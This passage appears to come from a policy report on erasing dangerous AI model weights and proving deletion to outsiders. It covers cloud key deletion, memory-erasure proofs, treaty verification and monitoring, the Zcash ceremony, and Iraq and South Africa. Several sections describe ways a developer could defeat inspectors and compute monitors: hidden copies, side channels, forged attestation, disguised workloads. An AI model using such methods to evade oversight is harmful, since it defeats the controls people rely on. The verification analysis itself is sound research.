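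Cryptographic erasure also leaves a complete encrypted copy of the model, which someone could decrypt if they later found the key or a flaw in the encryption. A developer should therefore destroy the key first, because that is quick, and then erase the encrypted files. Wei and colleagues describe a similar design for flash drives, in which the drive destroys its key and then erases every block. An inspector can take such a drive apart and confirm that the blocks are empty, but can't confirm that the drive destroyed its key.

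### Erasing files in the cloud

Cloud customers rent storage without controlling the disks. They usually don't know which disks hold their files, and they can't burn a disk that also holds other customers' files. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erasure may be the only viable option for cloud storage. In January 2026, IEEE was still writing its guide to sanitizing cloud systems.

Cloud providers generally encrypt stored files automatically, but this is not enough for cryptographic erasure, which requires deleting the encryption key. AWS customers can delete only the keys they manage themselves, not those that AWS manages or owns. A developer therefore has to create its own key and use it from the first upload.

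Several features that protect customers from losing data also make deletion harder. Versioning keeps old copies of a file when someone changes or deletes it. On AWS, an ordinary delete command in a versioned folder only hides the file behind a marker, and the customer has to delete each version separately to erase the file. Replication copies files to other regions, and deleting a version in one region doesn't automatically delete it in the others. Google Cloud also stores customers' data in several places, on both active and backup systems.

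Retention locks are stricter still, because they prevent anyone from deleting a file before a date the customer chooses. Customers often use them to stop criminals who break in from destroying backups. In the strictest mode on AWS, even the account's owner can't remove the lock. A developer that locked its checkpoints for a year would have to keep the files that long, but it could still make them unreadable by destroying the encryption key, since the lock only prevents the encrypted files from being deleted.

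The key services have delays of their own, because a customer who deletes a key by mistake loses everything encrypted with it. Google Cloud's *Key version states* and AWS's documentation give these waiting periods:

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Default wait | 30 days | 30 days |
| Shortest wait | 7 days | 24 hours, or none for keys that accept only imported key material |
| When the customer chooses the wait | When it schedules the deletion | When it creates the key |

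The wait before AWS deletes a key can last up to 24 hours longer than the customer chose. An older version of Google's page gives a maximum wait of 120 days. A developer that accepts Google's default when it creates a key can't shorten the wait after discovering that a model is dangerous.

Nobody can use the key during the waiting period, so the model is inaccessible unless somebody cancels the deletion. Both services allow cancellation, and Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* explains that a customer can restore a key at any point during the wait. The delay is sensible for ordinary customers, but it gives an intruder or a manager who changes their mind a week or a month to bring a dangerous model back. The developer should remove everyone's permission to cancel, and on AWS it can set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key.

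A server that has already obtained a data key may continue to use it after the developer schedules the master key for deletion and the key service blocks it. The developer therefore also needs to shut down the servers.

A key that exists in several regions takes longer to delete. According to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion*, the service won't delete the primary key while any replica remains, and the primary key can stay in this state indefinitely. Its waiting period begins only after AWS has deleted the last replica. Each stage takes at least seven days, so the whole process takes at least two weeks.

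The encrypted files may remain after the keys are deleted. Google Cloud said in a white paper, apparently from 2018, that removing deleted data from its active systems typically took about two months, and that its backup systems kept snapshots for up to 180 days. AWS's documentation on deleting keys gives no equivalent figure for files.

### A timetable for one model

Suppose a developer wants to erase a model with 500 billion weights, along with 50 checkpoints. The finished weights take up 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight, and each full checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes at 12 bytes per weight, so a complete set totals 301 terabytes. The developer has one set on AWS, one on Google Cloud and one on tape, each encrypted from the start with its own master key. Each cloud key exists in only one region, and the developer accepted Google's default waiting period.

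| Step | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Stop replication, backups and automatic jobs, and save the test records and the model's fingerprint | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Shut down every machine that has the weights in memory | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Destroy the tape key and its backups | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Schedule the AWS key for deletion with the shortest wait | Day 0 | Day 7 or 8 |
| Schedule the Google key for destruction | Day 0 | Day 30 |
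| Delete every version of the files in both clouds | Day 0 | About day 60 on Google's active systems |
| Burn the tapes | Day 1 | A few days later, including transport |
| Wait for Google's backups to expire | Day 0 | About day 180 |

The slowest step is waiting for Google's backups to expire, which could take longer than the table shows. If Google made a final backup on day 60 and kept it for the full 180 days, the encrypted files would remain until day 240.

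Most of the steps run at the same time, so the total time is the length of the longest one. The developer should start the longest waits first. Waiting for the Google key to disappear before deleting the files would add a month for no benefit.

Tape is much quicker to destroy if the developer is willing to burn it. A current LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 terabytes, so the archive fits on 17 cartridges. Overwriting one at the full speed of 400 megabytes a second takes 12.5 hours, and a single drive would need about nine days for all 17. The developer has no reason to overwrite the tapes unless it wants to reuse them.

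How soon the model becomes unrecoverable depends on who might try to recover it. An outside thief who copies the encrypted files after day 0 cannot use them without also breaking into the key services. The developer's administrators could restore the model on AWS for about a week and on Google for 30 days. After that, only the providers might have anything left. Google describes the end of its waiting period as the "logical" deletion of the key, so traces of the key may remain in its systems for some time. Using those traces to recover the model would presumably require Google's help or a very deep intrusion into its systems.

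The backups matter much more if the developer's key did not encrypt every copy of the weights. If an engineer uploaded one checkpoint to Google under Google's default encryption instead, destroying the developer's key would not affect that file, and a readable copy could remain in Google's backups for about six months after staff deleted it.

A developer could shorten the timetable by keeping the cloud master keys in its own hardware modules. AWS supports such external keys, which stay under the customer's control, and deleting AWS's record of a key does not affect the key itself. The developer could destroy the keys on day 0 without asking AWS or waiting a week. But it would have to run the modules reliably for years, because it would lose the model if they failed.

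## Proving to outsiders that a model is gone

A developer that has erased a model may need to convince a regulator, a court or a rival government that it is gone. An outsider can test whether a particular device still holds the weights. But nobody can directly test the claim that no device anywhere holds them, because a copy on a single disk would make it false and nobody can search every storage device in the world.

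Outsiders mostly care whether a copy survives anywhere, and evidence of deletion is useful to them only to the extent that a developer with a hidden copy would have trouble producing it. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has kept a secret copy. Its inspectors test every machine the developer has declared and find nothing. A developer with a disk hidden elsewhere would have passed the same test, so the rival has no reason to change its estimate. If the inspectors had a method that finds hidden copies half the time, a clean result would lower the estimate to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18 per cent.

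### Why verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem

Barnett argues that once other governments know a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. A tamper-proof log of the many copies that training creates would help, but someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, a physical by-product of computing such as the power a chip draws or the radio waves it gives off. The log would not record this.

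Security measures normally protect a company from outsiders, but here the inspectors have to guard mainly against the company itself, which owns the building and can open the machines. Barnett notes that a developer could get weights out of secure hardware much more easily than a thief could.

Barnett wants governments to keep monitoring a developer even after it has deleted a dangerous model, because a hidden copy could remain. Governments would also have to monitor any small cluster that could run such a copy, so Barnett thinks preventing the training of dangerous models would be far cheaper.

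Barnett argues from what a cheater could do and doesn't measure how often cheating would succeed. Barnett gives no example of anyone extracting a frontier model through a side channel, and a dishonest developer would have simpler options, such as copying a checkpoint before the log started. But the conclusion doesn't depend on side channels, because it needs only one way of copying the model that inspectors can't rule out.

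### How a device can prove that it has erased its memory

The narrower claim has a neat solution, at least for simple devices. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to remove malicious software from cheap sensors without opening them. In their method a trusted computer, the verifier, fills the device's memory with random data so that there is no room for anything else:

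1. The verifier generates as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and sends them.
2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. After sending the last bit, the verifier asks for the data back.
4. The device returns the data, and the verifier compares them with what it sent.

The verifier has to send all the data before it asks for any back. Otherwise the device could return each bit as it arrived without storing any. The data also have to be random, because a device could compress a long run of zeros and keep old data in the space it freed.

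The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose the device has n bits of memory and someone has programmed it to keep s bits of old data. The remaining n − s bits can be in at most 2<sup>n−s</sup> different states, and each state produces one reply. But the verifier chose from 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely strings, so the chance that the reply is correct is at most

2<sup>n−s</sup> / 2<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>−s</sup>.

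In effect, the device has to guess the s bits it had no room to store. If s is 10, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If s is 100, the chance is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, and 100 bits is a tiny fraction of a 1-terabyte model, which has 8 trillion. A faster processor doesn't help, because the proof doesn't assume that any calculation is difficult.

Filling 10 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 2.2 hours, and sending the data back takes just as long. Perito and Tsudik shorten the second step by having the device send back only a short checksum that depends on all the data and on a key. The key is the last 128 or more bits that the verifier sends, so the device can't start the calculation until everything else has arrived. An ordinary checksum without a key would be insecure because the device could update it as the data arrived and discard the data.

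The verifier can save more time by checking a random sample of blocks. If the device failed to store a fraction f of the blocks, the chance that t checks all miss the unstored ones is (1 − f)<sup>t</sup>. A developer that hides a 1-terabyte model on a 10-terabyte machine has to leave a tenth of the blocks unstored, and 100 checks would miss this only about 0.003 per cent of the time. But spot checks would almost certainly miss a 32-byte encryption key. If an encrypted copy of the model survives elsewhere, the key is as dangerous as the weights, so the verifier would have to check the whole memory. Even a full check could not rule out a copy of the key kept outside the machine, for example on paper.

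Researchers have tested these protocols only on very small devices. Perito and Tsudik's sensor had 644 kilobytes of memory and took about a minute to receive the random data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes. All seven protocols were feasible, though they could take several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. A 10-terabyte server has about 23 million times as much memory as the largest of those three devices.

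Some protocols avoid the long transfer by sending a short random number from which the device calculates enough data to fill its memory. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, one of these can prove that the whole memory is full, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size, which would be far too slow for terabytes. Another is much faster but guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. For a server, the original method of sending all the random data is probably still the most practical.

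### Why a data centre is harder to test

The proof assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has and that nobody has altered the hardware. Perito and Tsudik say it would be easy to prove that no software test of this kind can withstand hardware changes. A developer could install a drive that reports 10 terabytes but has 11, keep a 1-terabyte model in the extra space, and pass the test every time.

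Even an honest server has hidden memory in its processors, network cards and drive controllers, and the verifier's random data may never reach the spare cells in its flash drives. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that these protocols don't aim to prevent forensic recovery of old data. Inspectors would therefore have to take some machines apart, and burning the drives may be simpler.

The proof also assumes that the device gets no outside help. A cheating device could send the random data to another machine, keep the weights, and fetch the data back when the verifier asks for it. A metal box that blocks radio signals can isolate a sensor, but a fast network connects the servers in a data centre, so inspectors would have to disconnect each server or test them all at once. If they tested connected servers one by one, staff could move the weights to a machine that had already passed. Filling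 1,000 servers of 10 terabytes each would take 93 days over a single 10-gigabit connection, or 2.2 hours if each server had its own.

Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, try to detect outside help by timing. The verifier asks for random blocks and measures how quickly each comes back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a microsecond of the request must have come from less than 150 metres away. The guarantee is slightly weaker than in the original method. In an example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed requests to a device with 8 kilobytes of memory show that it has erased at least 90 per cent of that memory, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cheating device would pass.

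Timing is much less useful in a data centre, where the helper may be in the next rack. A flash drive typically takes tens of microseconds to return a block, while a fast network can fetch one from a neighbouring machine's memory in a few microseconds. The verifier couldn't tell from the delay whether the block came from the drive or the neighbouring machine.

Passing the test also shows only that the server did not hold the weights at that moment. The server's owner could copy them to a portable drive beforehand and load them again the next day.

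### What other evidence can show

Inspectors can combine a technical test with documents, witnesses and surveillance. Each can reveal some kinds of cheating but not others.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of destruction | Which devices someone says they destroyed, and who is responsible for the statement | Leave a device off the list |
| Witnessed destruction | That particular disks no longer exist | Copy the disks beforehand, or hand over decoys |
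| Audit logs | Copies that staff made with the company's usual tools | Use a route that isn't logged, or copy before logging begins |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine is running | Forge the machine's reports, or use a machine that doesn't make any |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between different people's accounts | Tell very few people, and choose good liars |
| Whistleblower protection | A hidden copy that an unhappy employee knows about | Involve only loyal people |
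| Continuing inspection | Later use of the model on monitored machines | Use other machines, or leave the copy unused |

Certificates work better for hardware than for weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid governments to destroy AI processors without supervision. Even a broken processor would count as working until inspectors had arranged a certificate of its destruction. Governments would also keep a register of processors with their serial numbers. A diverted processor would leave a gap in that register, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so no gap would reveal the copy.

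Witnesses need to confirm that the right model is being destroyed. A developer could give them the hash of the model's file as soon as training ends. Before the disks go into the furnace, the witnesses can hash the file on them and check that the two hashes match. They would also need to run the model in isolation and confirm that it has the dangerous ability, since the developer could have supplied the hash of a harmless model. These checks rule out a decoy, but they can't show that no other copies exist. Without witnesses, outsiders have even less evidence. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and then struggled to prove it had done so.

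Hardware attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip records which software has loaded and signs the record with the key, so an outsider can check it remotely. Inspectors could use this to confirm that a server runs only software that blocks the export of weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar system for proving a chip's location and identifies protecting the key as its main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could sign false reports. The paper also warns that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

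Some AI processors can also clear their own memory securely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works in Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data while a processor is using it. When the software releases memory, it sends cryptographically signed commands to a dedicated part of the processor, which overwrites the old contents. Overwriting is useful evidence that the weights are no longer in that processor's memory, but it doesn't affect copies on disks.

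*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as the methods closest to being ready. Both have precedents and need no new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

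Reports from staff are much more likely to expose secret training than a secret copy of a model, because more people know about the training. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of reporting it. A secret training programme with 200 staff would almost certainly be exposed within a year, while a hidden disk that two people know about would have about a 10 per cent chance of being exposed. Legal protection and rewards could raise the 5 per cent figure, but they can't help if the only person who knows about the disk is the one who hid it.

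### Monitoring the developer's computing instead

Barnett's alternative is to look for signs that someone is running the model. This is more practical because a disk can sit unnoticed for years, while a running model needs expensive processors and electricity. But looking for use doesn't remove the danger that someone will steal an idle copy.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to monitor processors from outside, using a coil that senses electric current. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of a processor's activity and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work, which was idling and running AI models. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the processor was training a model, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Because the monitor needed no examples of forbidden work, it might also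 catch tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

This result is encouraging for a treaty that bans training, though it comes from a preprint and a small amount of data. It is much less useful after a deletion, because running a supposedly deleted model is the same kind of work as running a permitted one, so Kimpson's monitor would probably classify it as normal.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more specific check. Inspectors would get temporary access to a developer's code and record the pattern of power use and network traffic while a given approved model ran on a set number of processors. They would then investigate any activity that didn't match an approved pattern. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years, but they don't know how much the patterns would vary. A forbidden model with the same structure as an approved one would presumably be hard to detect, because it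 performs the same arithmetic on different numbers.

Monitoring also covers only the machines that governments know about and consider large enough to matter. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, governments would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. Someone with a hidden copy of such a model could therefore run it on an unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to prevent large training runs, which would be impractically slow on 16 processors, and they acknowledge that controlling the use of a dangerous model would require more invasive measures.

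### Stored weights in proposed agreements

Most recent proposals avoid having to verify deletion by allowing existing models to remain. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models, partly because nobody can stop the use of weights that are already public. They would prohibit only extensive further training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on their treaty, likewise assumes that companies could still offer existing models after stopping frontier research.

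The draft treaty lets inspectors order a pause if a medium-sized training run produces worrying abilities. They can also ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. This could help them judge how dangerous the model is, but it might also leave the inspectorate with a copy that somebody would have to delete. The article on training contains no procedure for deleting that copy or the developer's checkpoints.

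Baker and colleagues think that six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to national intelligence work, could eventually verify rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They do not cover a single copy of a model running on a dozen processors. They also expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until there has been much more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the mechanisms best suited to checking a treaty are mostly still speculative or in need of development, and that those available now have limited use for treaties.

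Scher and Thiergart come closest to a solution for stored weights. They propose confining a model to a few physical sites from the start of training, with security strong enough to stop insiders as well as thieves, and letting the other side check that security. If inspectors had watched from the start and were confident that no copy had ever left, they could witness the destruction of everything inside and have good indirect evidence that the model was gone. Side channels would still leave some doubt, and Scher and Thiergart expect that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. A developer that trained its model without inspectors present can't produce this kind of evidence afterwards, because it could already have made a secret copy.

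### Why quantum certified deletion can't help

Cryptographers have found a way to prove that someone has given up information, but it doesn't work for ordinary files. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare it to lending someone a locked safe. If the borrower returns the safe unopened and never had the key, the owner knows that the borrower can't read the contents, even if the key later becomes public. A borrower could copy ordinary encrypted data before returning it, but the method can work with quantum states, which in general can't be copied.

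In simplified form, the sender prepares a series of particles of light and encodes one bit in each, using one of two settings chosen at random. The half encoded with one setting carry a secret needed to read the message, and the rest serve as a check. To prove deletion, the recipient measures every particle with the check setting and reports the results. This destroys the secret, because measuring a particle with the wrong setting gives a random answer and erases the original bit. A cheat who measured everything with the other setting to learn the secret would have to guess the check bits, and with 100 check bits would guess them all correctly about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts.

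*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) states that after a successful deletion, the message stays hidden even if the recipient later obtains the key. This guarantee covers a recipient who had the encrypted message but not the key. A developer, however, has had its model's weights in readable form since training began, and has stored them as ordinary bits that anyone with access can copy without leaving a trace. Encoding the weights in quantum states now would only add another copy, and running the model would turn that copy back into ordinary numbers.

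Certified deletion might one day be useful for storage. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) describes a scenario in which a user uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server. A provider that held an encrypted backup of a model, but never its key, could then prove that it had given up the backup. The proof would cover only that provider's copy, and quantum computers can't currently store that much data.

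### The Zcash ceremony

The cryptocurrency Zcash is an example of people destroying a digital secret in a way meant to convince outsiders it was gone. Zcash hides the details of payments while letting everyone check that no one has created money from nothing. In 2016 this required its developers to calculate a set of public numbers from a secret. Anyone who kept the secret could have counterfeited coins undetected.

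In October 2016, six people in different places each generated part of the secret. They used their parts to calculate the public numbers together without combining the parts, then destroyed the parts. They worked on computers with no network connection and passed data in and out on DVDs. One participant, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, did his calculations in a car while driving through British Columbia and later burned the computer's components with a torch. A counterfeiter would have needed all six parts to rebuild the secret, so one honest and careful participant was enough to keep Zcash safe.

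Unlike the Zcash design, deleting a model fails if even one copy survives. Suppose each of six people has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to destroy what they hold. The Zcash design fails only if all six people fail, and the chance of that is 0.05<sup>6</sup>, or about 1 in 64 million. If each person instead holds a full copy of a model, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent.

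A developer could borrow the Zcash design for a quarantined copy by splitting the decryption key among six holders and requiring all six shares to decrypt it. One honest holder could then make the copy permanently unreadable by destroying their share, though a careless holder could also do so by accident. The design can't cover the original weights, because ordinary training needs them in readable form, whereas the complete Zcash secret never had to exist in one place.

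Even a well-designed ceremony left a way to counterfeit coins. In 2018 a Zcash cryptographer discovered that the published record of the ceremony contained unnecessary numbers that would have let anyone do this without the secret, even if every participant had destroyed their part of it as promised. The developers fixed the flaw before announcing it in 2019, and said they had found no evidence that anyone had used it. Zcash has since adopted a method that doesn't need a secret of this kind.

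### The Guardian's hard drives

One of the six Zcash participants used a false name, and in 2022 he turned out to be Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor. Three years before the ceremony, the British government had demanded that *The Guardian* hand over or destroy its copies of the secret documents Snowden had taken. Officials argued that foreign spies could steal the files from the newspaper's offices.

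On 20 July 2013 *Guardian* staff took angle grinders and drills to the computers in the basement of their London building. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told the staff what to destroy, took photographs and watched until the work was finished. The campaign group Privacy International later examined the remains and found that the technicians had targeted chips that controlled the keyboard and trackpad as well as the hard drives, perhaps because such chips can store small amounts of data.

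The evidence for the narrower claim was about as good as it can get. Experts from the opposing side chose the components, watched the work and left with a record of it. But Alan Rusbridger, the newspaper's editor, had already told the government that there were other copies in the United States and Brazil, and the *Guardian* continued to report on the documents from New York. The destruction only removed one place from which a spy could steal the files. The government knew this only because Rusbridger had told it about the other copies.

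## What Iraq and South Africa show about destruction without witnesses

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons that the United Nations had ordered it to give up, then spent nearly 12 years failing to convince other governments that they were gone. South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons without outside inspectors present, but international inspectors accepted its account about two years after hearing it. Destroying weapons this way is called unilateral destruction. A developer that deletes a dangerous model and announces it afterwards would be in a similar position.

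### Iraq's secret destruction

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, soon after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Economic sanctions would continue until Iraq had fully complied (Arms Control Association). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the nuclear inspections, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Under the procedure described in UNSCOM (1999), Iraq would disclose what it had, and inspectors would check the disclosure and then supervise the destruction.

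Iraq destroyed many of the weapons before disclosing them. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, records Iraq's explanation. Iraqi officials said they had held back some weapons for about two months because they thought the country's existence was at risk. In early July 1991, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industry, ordered staff to destroy them. The officials said they had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process" with the inspectors.

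In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had kept banned weapons after the resolution and secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It still hid its biological weapons. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq had originally failed to declare two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons.

UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) describes how Iraq disclosed its biological programme in stages. In April and May 1991 Iraq declared nothing biological. In August it admitted to laboratory research at one site. By then it had stripped its main production complex, Al Hakam, of obvious signs of its purpose and converted it to make animal feed. UNSCOM later learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought far more nutrients for growing bacteria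 than research would need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. After Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan the next month, Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with them.

By then the inspectors had little reason to trust any Iraqi statement. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how they moved beyond checking Iraq's declarations to investigation and forensic analysis. Every new admission suggested that Iraq might be hiding more, so even a truthful declaration could not remove the doubt. UNMOVIC concludes that it is "in many cases" impossible for a country to prove it has no weapons left.

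### An account that would not balance

The R-400, an aircraft bomb that Iraq could fill with chemical or biological agents, illustrates the difficulty. Iraq said that it had filled 157 of these bombs with biological agents and that it burned and blew up those 157 at the Al Aziziyah firing range in 1991. A senior official told UNSCOM that Iraq had also destroyed the list of serial numbers and contents.

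Inspectors supervised a dig at the range in 1997 but stopped because of unexploded bombs. In February 2003 Iraq began digging again and invited UNMOVIC to watch. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) reports that this dig recovered eight intact bombs and parts of 96 others. Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives the figures needed for a balance:

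| R-400 bombs with biological agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declared total | 157 |
| Recovered by 1997 | 24 |
| Recovered in early 2003 | 104 |
| Unaccounted for: 157 − 24 − 104 | 29 |

The recovered bombs supported Iraq's account. Liquid from two of the intact bombs contained fragments of anthrax DNA and the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the anthrax. The missing 29 were about 18 per cent of the declared total, and they may have been in pieces too small to count or in ground that nobody had dug up by the time the inspectors left in March 2003.

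But recovering all 157 would not have proved that Iraq had destroyed all its biological bombs, because 157 was Iraq's own figure. Iraq had ordered 200 bomb bodies for biological use. If it had filled every one, 72 would be missing instead of 29, and UNMOVIC suspected that there might have been further orders. The metal base plates that survived the explosions looked the same on chemical and biological bombs, so some of the 128 recovered bombs may not have been biological. A photograph also showed biological R-400s in October 1991, two months after Iraq said it had destroyed the last of them, at an air base it had never listed as a storage site.

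UNSCOM verified the destruction of 73 to 75 of the 75 chemical and biological missile warheads that Iraq declared. UNMOVIC still doubted the total of 75, because Iraq had changed its account of the warheads several times and at least 16 of the structural rings used to build such warheads were missing.

Physical evidence can also disappear between inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, describes a piece of missile debris that inspectors recorded in 1992. They could not find it when they checked in 1996, so they returned the missile's engine to the list of missing items. On another fragment they could read only part of the serial number, and neither of their two guesses at the full number matched a missile that Iraq had received.

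Some of Iraq's mistakes were probably honest. UNMOVIC (2004) reports that in 1997 inspectors found 14 missing mustard gas shells abandoned at an ammunition depot. In January 2003 they found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, and Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. That explanation was plausible for an army that had dispersed its weapons before a war, but UNMOVIC could reasonably take the discovery as a sign that Iraq had no complete inventory. An innocent explanation also did little to help Iraq because its government had already lied about its stocks.

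### What the search found and what disbelief had cost

In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had probably made more anthrax than it declared and kept some of it. "It might still exist," he said (Dawn's *Excerpts from UN weapons report*). In June, after the invasion, he warned against assuming that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for, or assuming that they did not exist (UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003)).

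The searchers who followed found no large stockpiles. UNMOVIC (2004) quotes David Kay, the survey group's first leader, as telling the US Senate that it was "unlikely that there were large stockpiles" of deployed chemical and biological weapons. In its main report later that year, the group concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, apart from some old and abandoned munitions. The group thought Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents too, but it could not document that the destruction was complete, even though it could search throughout the country and question captured scientists.

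This was partly because Iraqi staff had concealed the destruction. The Iraq Survey Group found that when Iraq confessed to its biological programme in 1995, those involved decided not to disclose where they had moved and destroyed the bulk agents. One scientist told the group that Iraq had destroyed three tons of anthrax at Al Aziziyah. The inspectors had been right that Iraq was hiding something, but at least some of it was evidence that Iraq had destroyed the agents.

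Sanctions lasted from August 1990 to May 2003 and greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis. The missing weapons were also the main public argument for the invasion, which had other causes too. The US government had supported removing Saddam Hussein since 1998, the attacks of September 2001 had made it less willing to accept risks, and intelligence agencies wrongly claimed that Iraq was producing new weapons. Better records of what happened in 1991 might not have prevented the war, but they would have weakened the case for it.

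### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa's white minority government began its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, said the decision was made "as early as 1974", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The government completed six bombs, then dismantled them and melted down the uranium before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Countries that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

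An IAEA team arrived in November 1991 to check South Africa's inventory. The team examined old operating and accounting records and measured the nuclear material itself, according to *在南非的核查* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos 1995), an account of the work by three agency officials. South Africa had not yet admitted that it ever had bombs. De Klerk did so on 24 March 1993, in an announcement that *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian 1995) calls surprising. The IAEA then added weapons experts to its team and extended its work to the former bomb programme. *在南非的核查* gives the number of devices as seven, presumably because it includes one that South Africa never finished.

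The inspectors had to check both that the declared material was there and that South Africa had declared all of it. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations about the IAEA's work in the 1990s, calls these correctness and completeness. Completeness is much harder to establish, but inspectors can estimate it for uranium.

Natural uranium contains about 0.711 per cent uranium-235, the type that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant divides the uranium into a small product with a high share of uranium-235 and a large quantity of waste with a low share. The plant can't create or destroy uranium-235, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. If F is the weight of natural uranium fed in, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the weight of the product is

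P = F × (f − w) / (p − w).

A hypothetical plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and makes a product that is 90 per cent uranium-235. It has made about 458 kilograms of product if its waste contains 0.30 per cent uranium-235, and about 514 kilograms if the waste contains 0.25 per cent. The difference of about 55 kilograms is roughly what one South African bomb contained. Inspectors can therefore detect that a government has hidden a bomb's worth of uranium only if they know how much uranium the plant took in and measure the waste precisely.

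South Africa made this calculation possible by keeping its plant's operating records and letting inspectors into closed facilities. It invited the IAEA to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The agency reported in September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what its plant could have produced. By 1995 it was satisfied that South Africa had accounted for its nuclear material and ended the programme (South African History Online's *SA signs Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). Such a balance has a margin of error, so the agency could not rule out a small missing quantity.

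South Africa said that it had already destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and computer software, according to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023). It had also destroyed policy documents, so historians know less about what the government meant to do with its bombs and who may have helped to build them. Inspectors could not rule out that someone had copied the drawings. They accepted this because drawings are of little use without a large quantity of enriched uranium, and they had accounted for the uranium.

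### Why one government was believed

The two countries differed in almost every way that could affect their credibility.

| | Iraq | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Destroyed many and hid others until 1995 | Kept production records, destroyed designs and policy papers |
| Candour | Made admissions late, often under pressure, and revised them | Hid the bombs for 20 months after joining the treaty, then disclosed them |
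| Access | Blocked or disputed some inspections | Invited inspectors to all past sites |
| Motive to bluff | Wanted Iran to fear that it was still armed | Had no obvious motive, and wanted to end its isolation |
| Measurable material | Little for chemical and biological agents | Enriched uranium |

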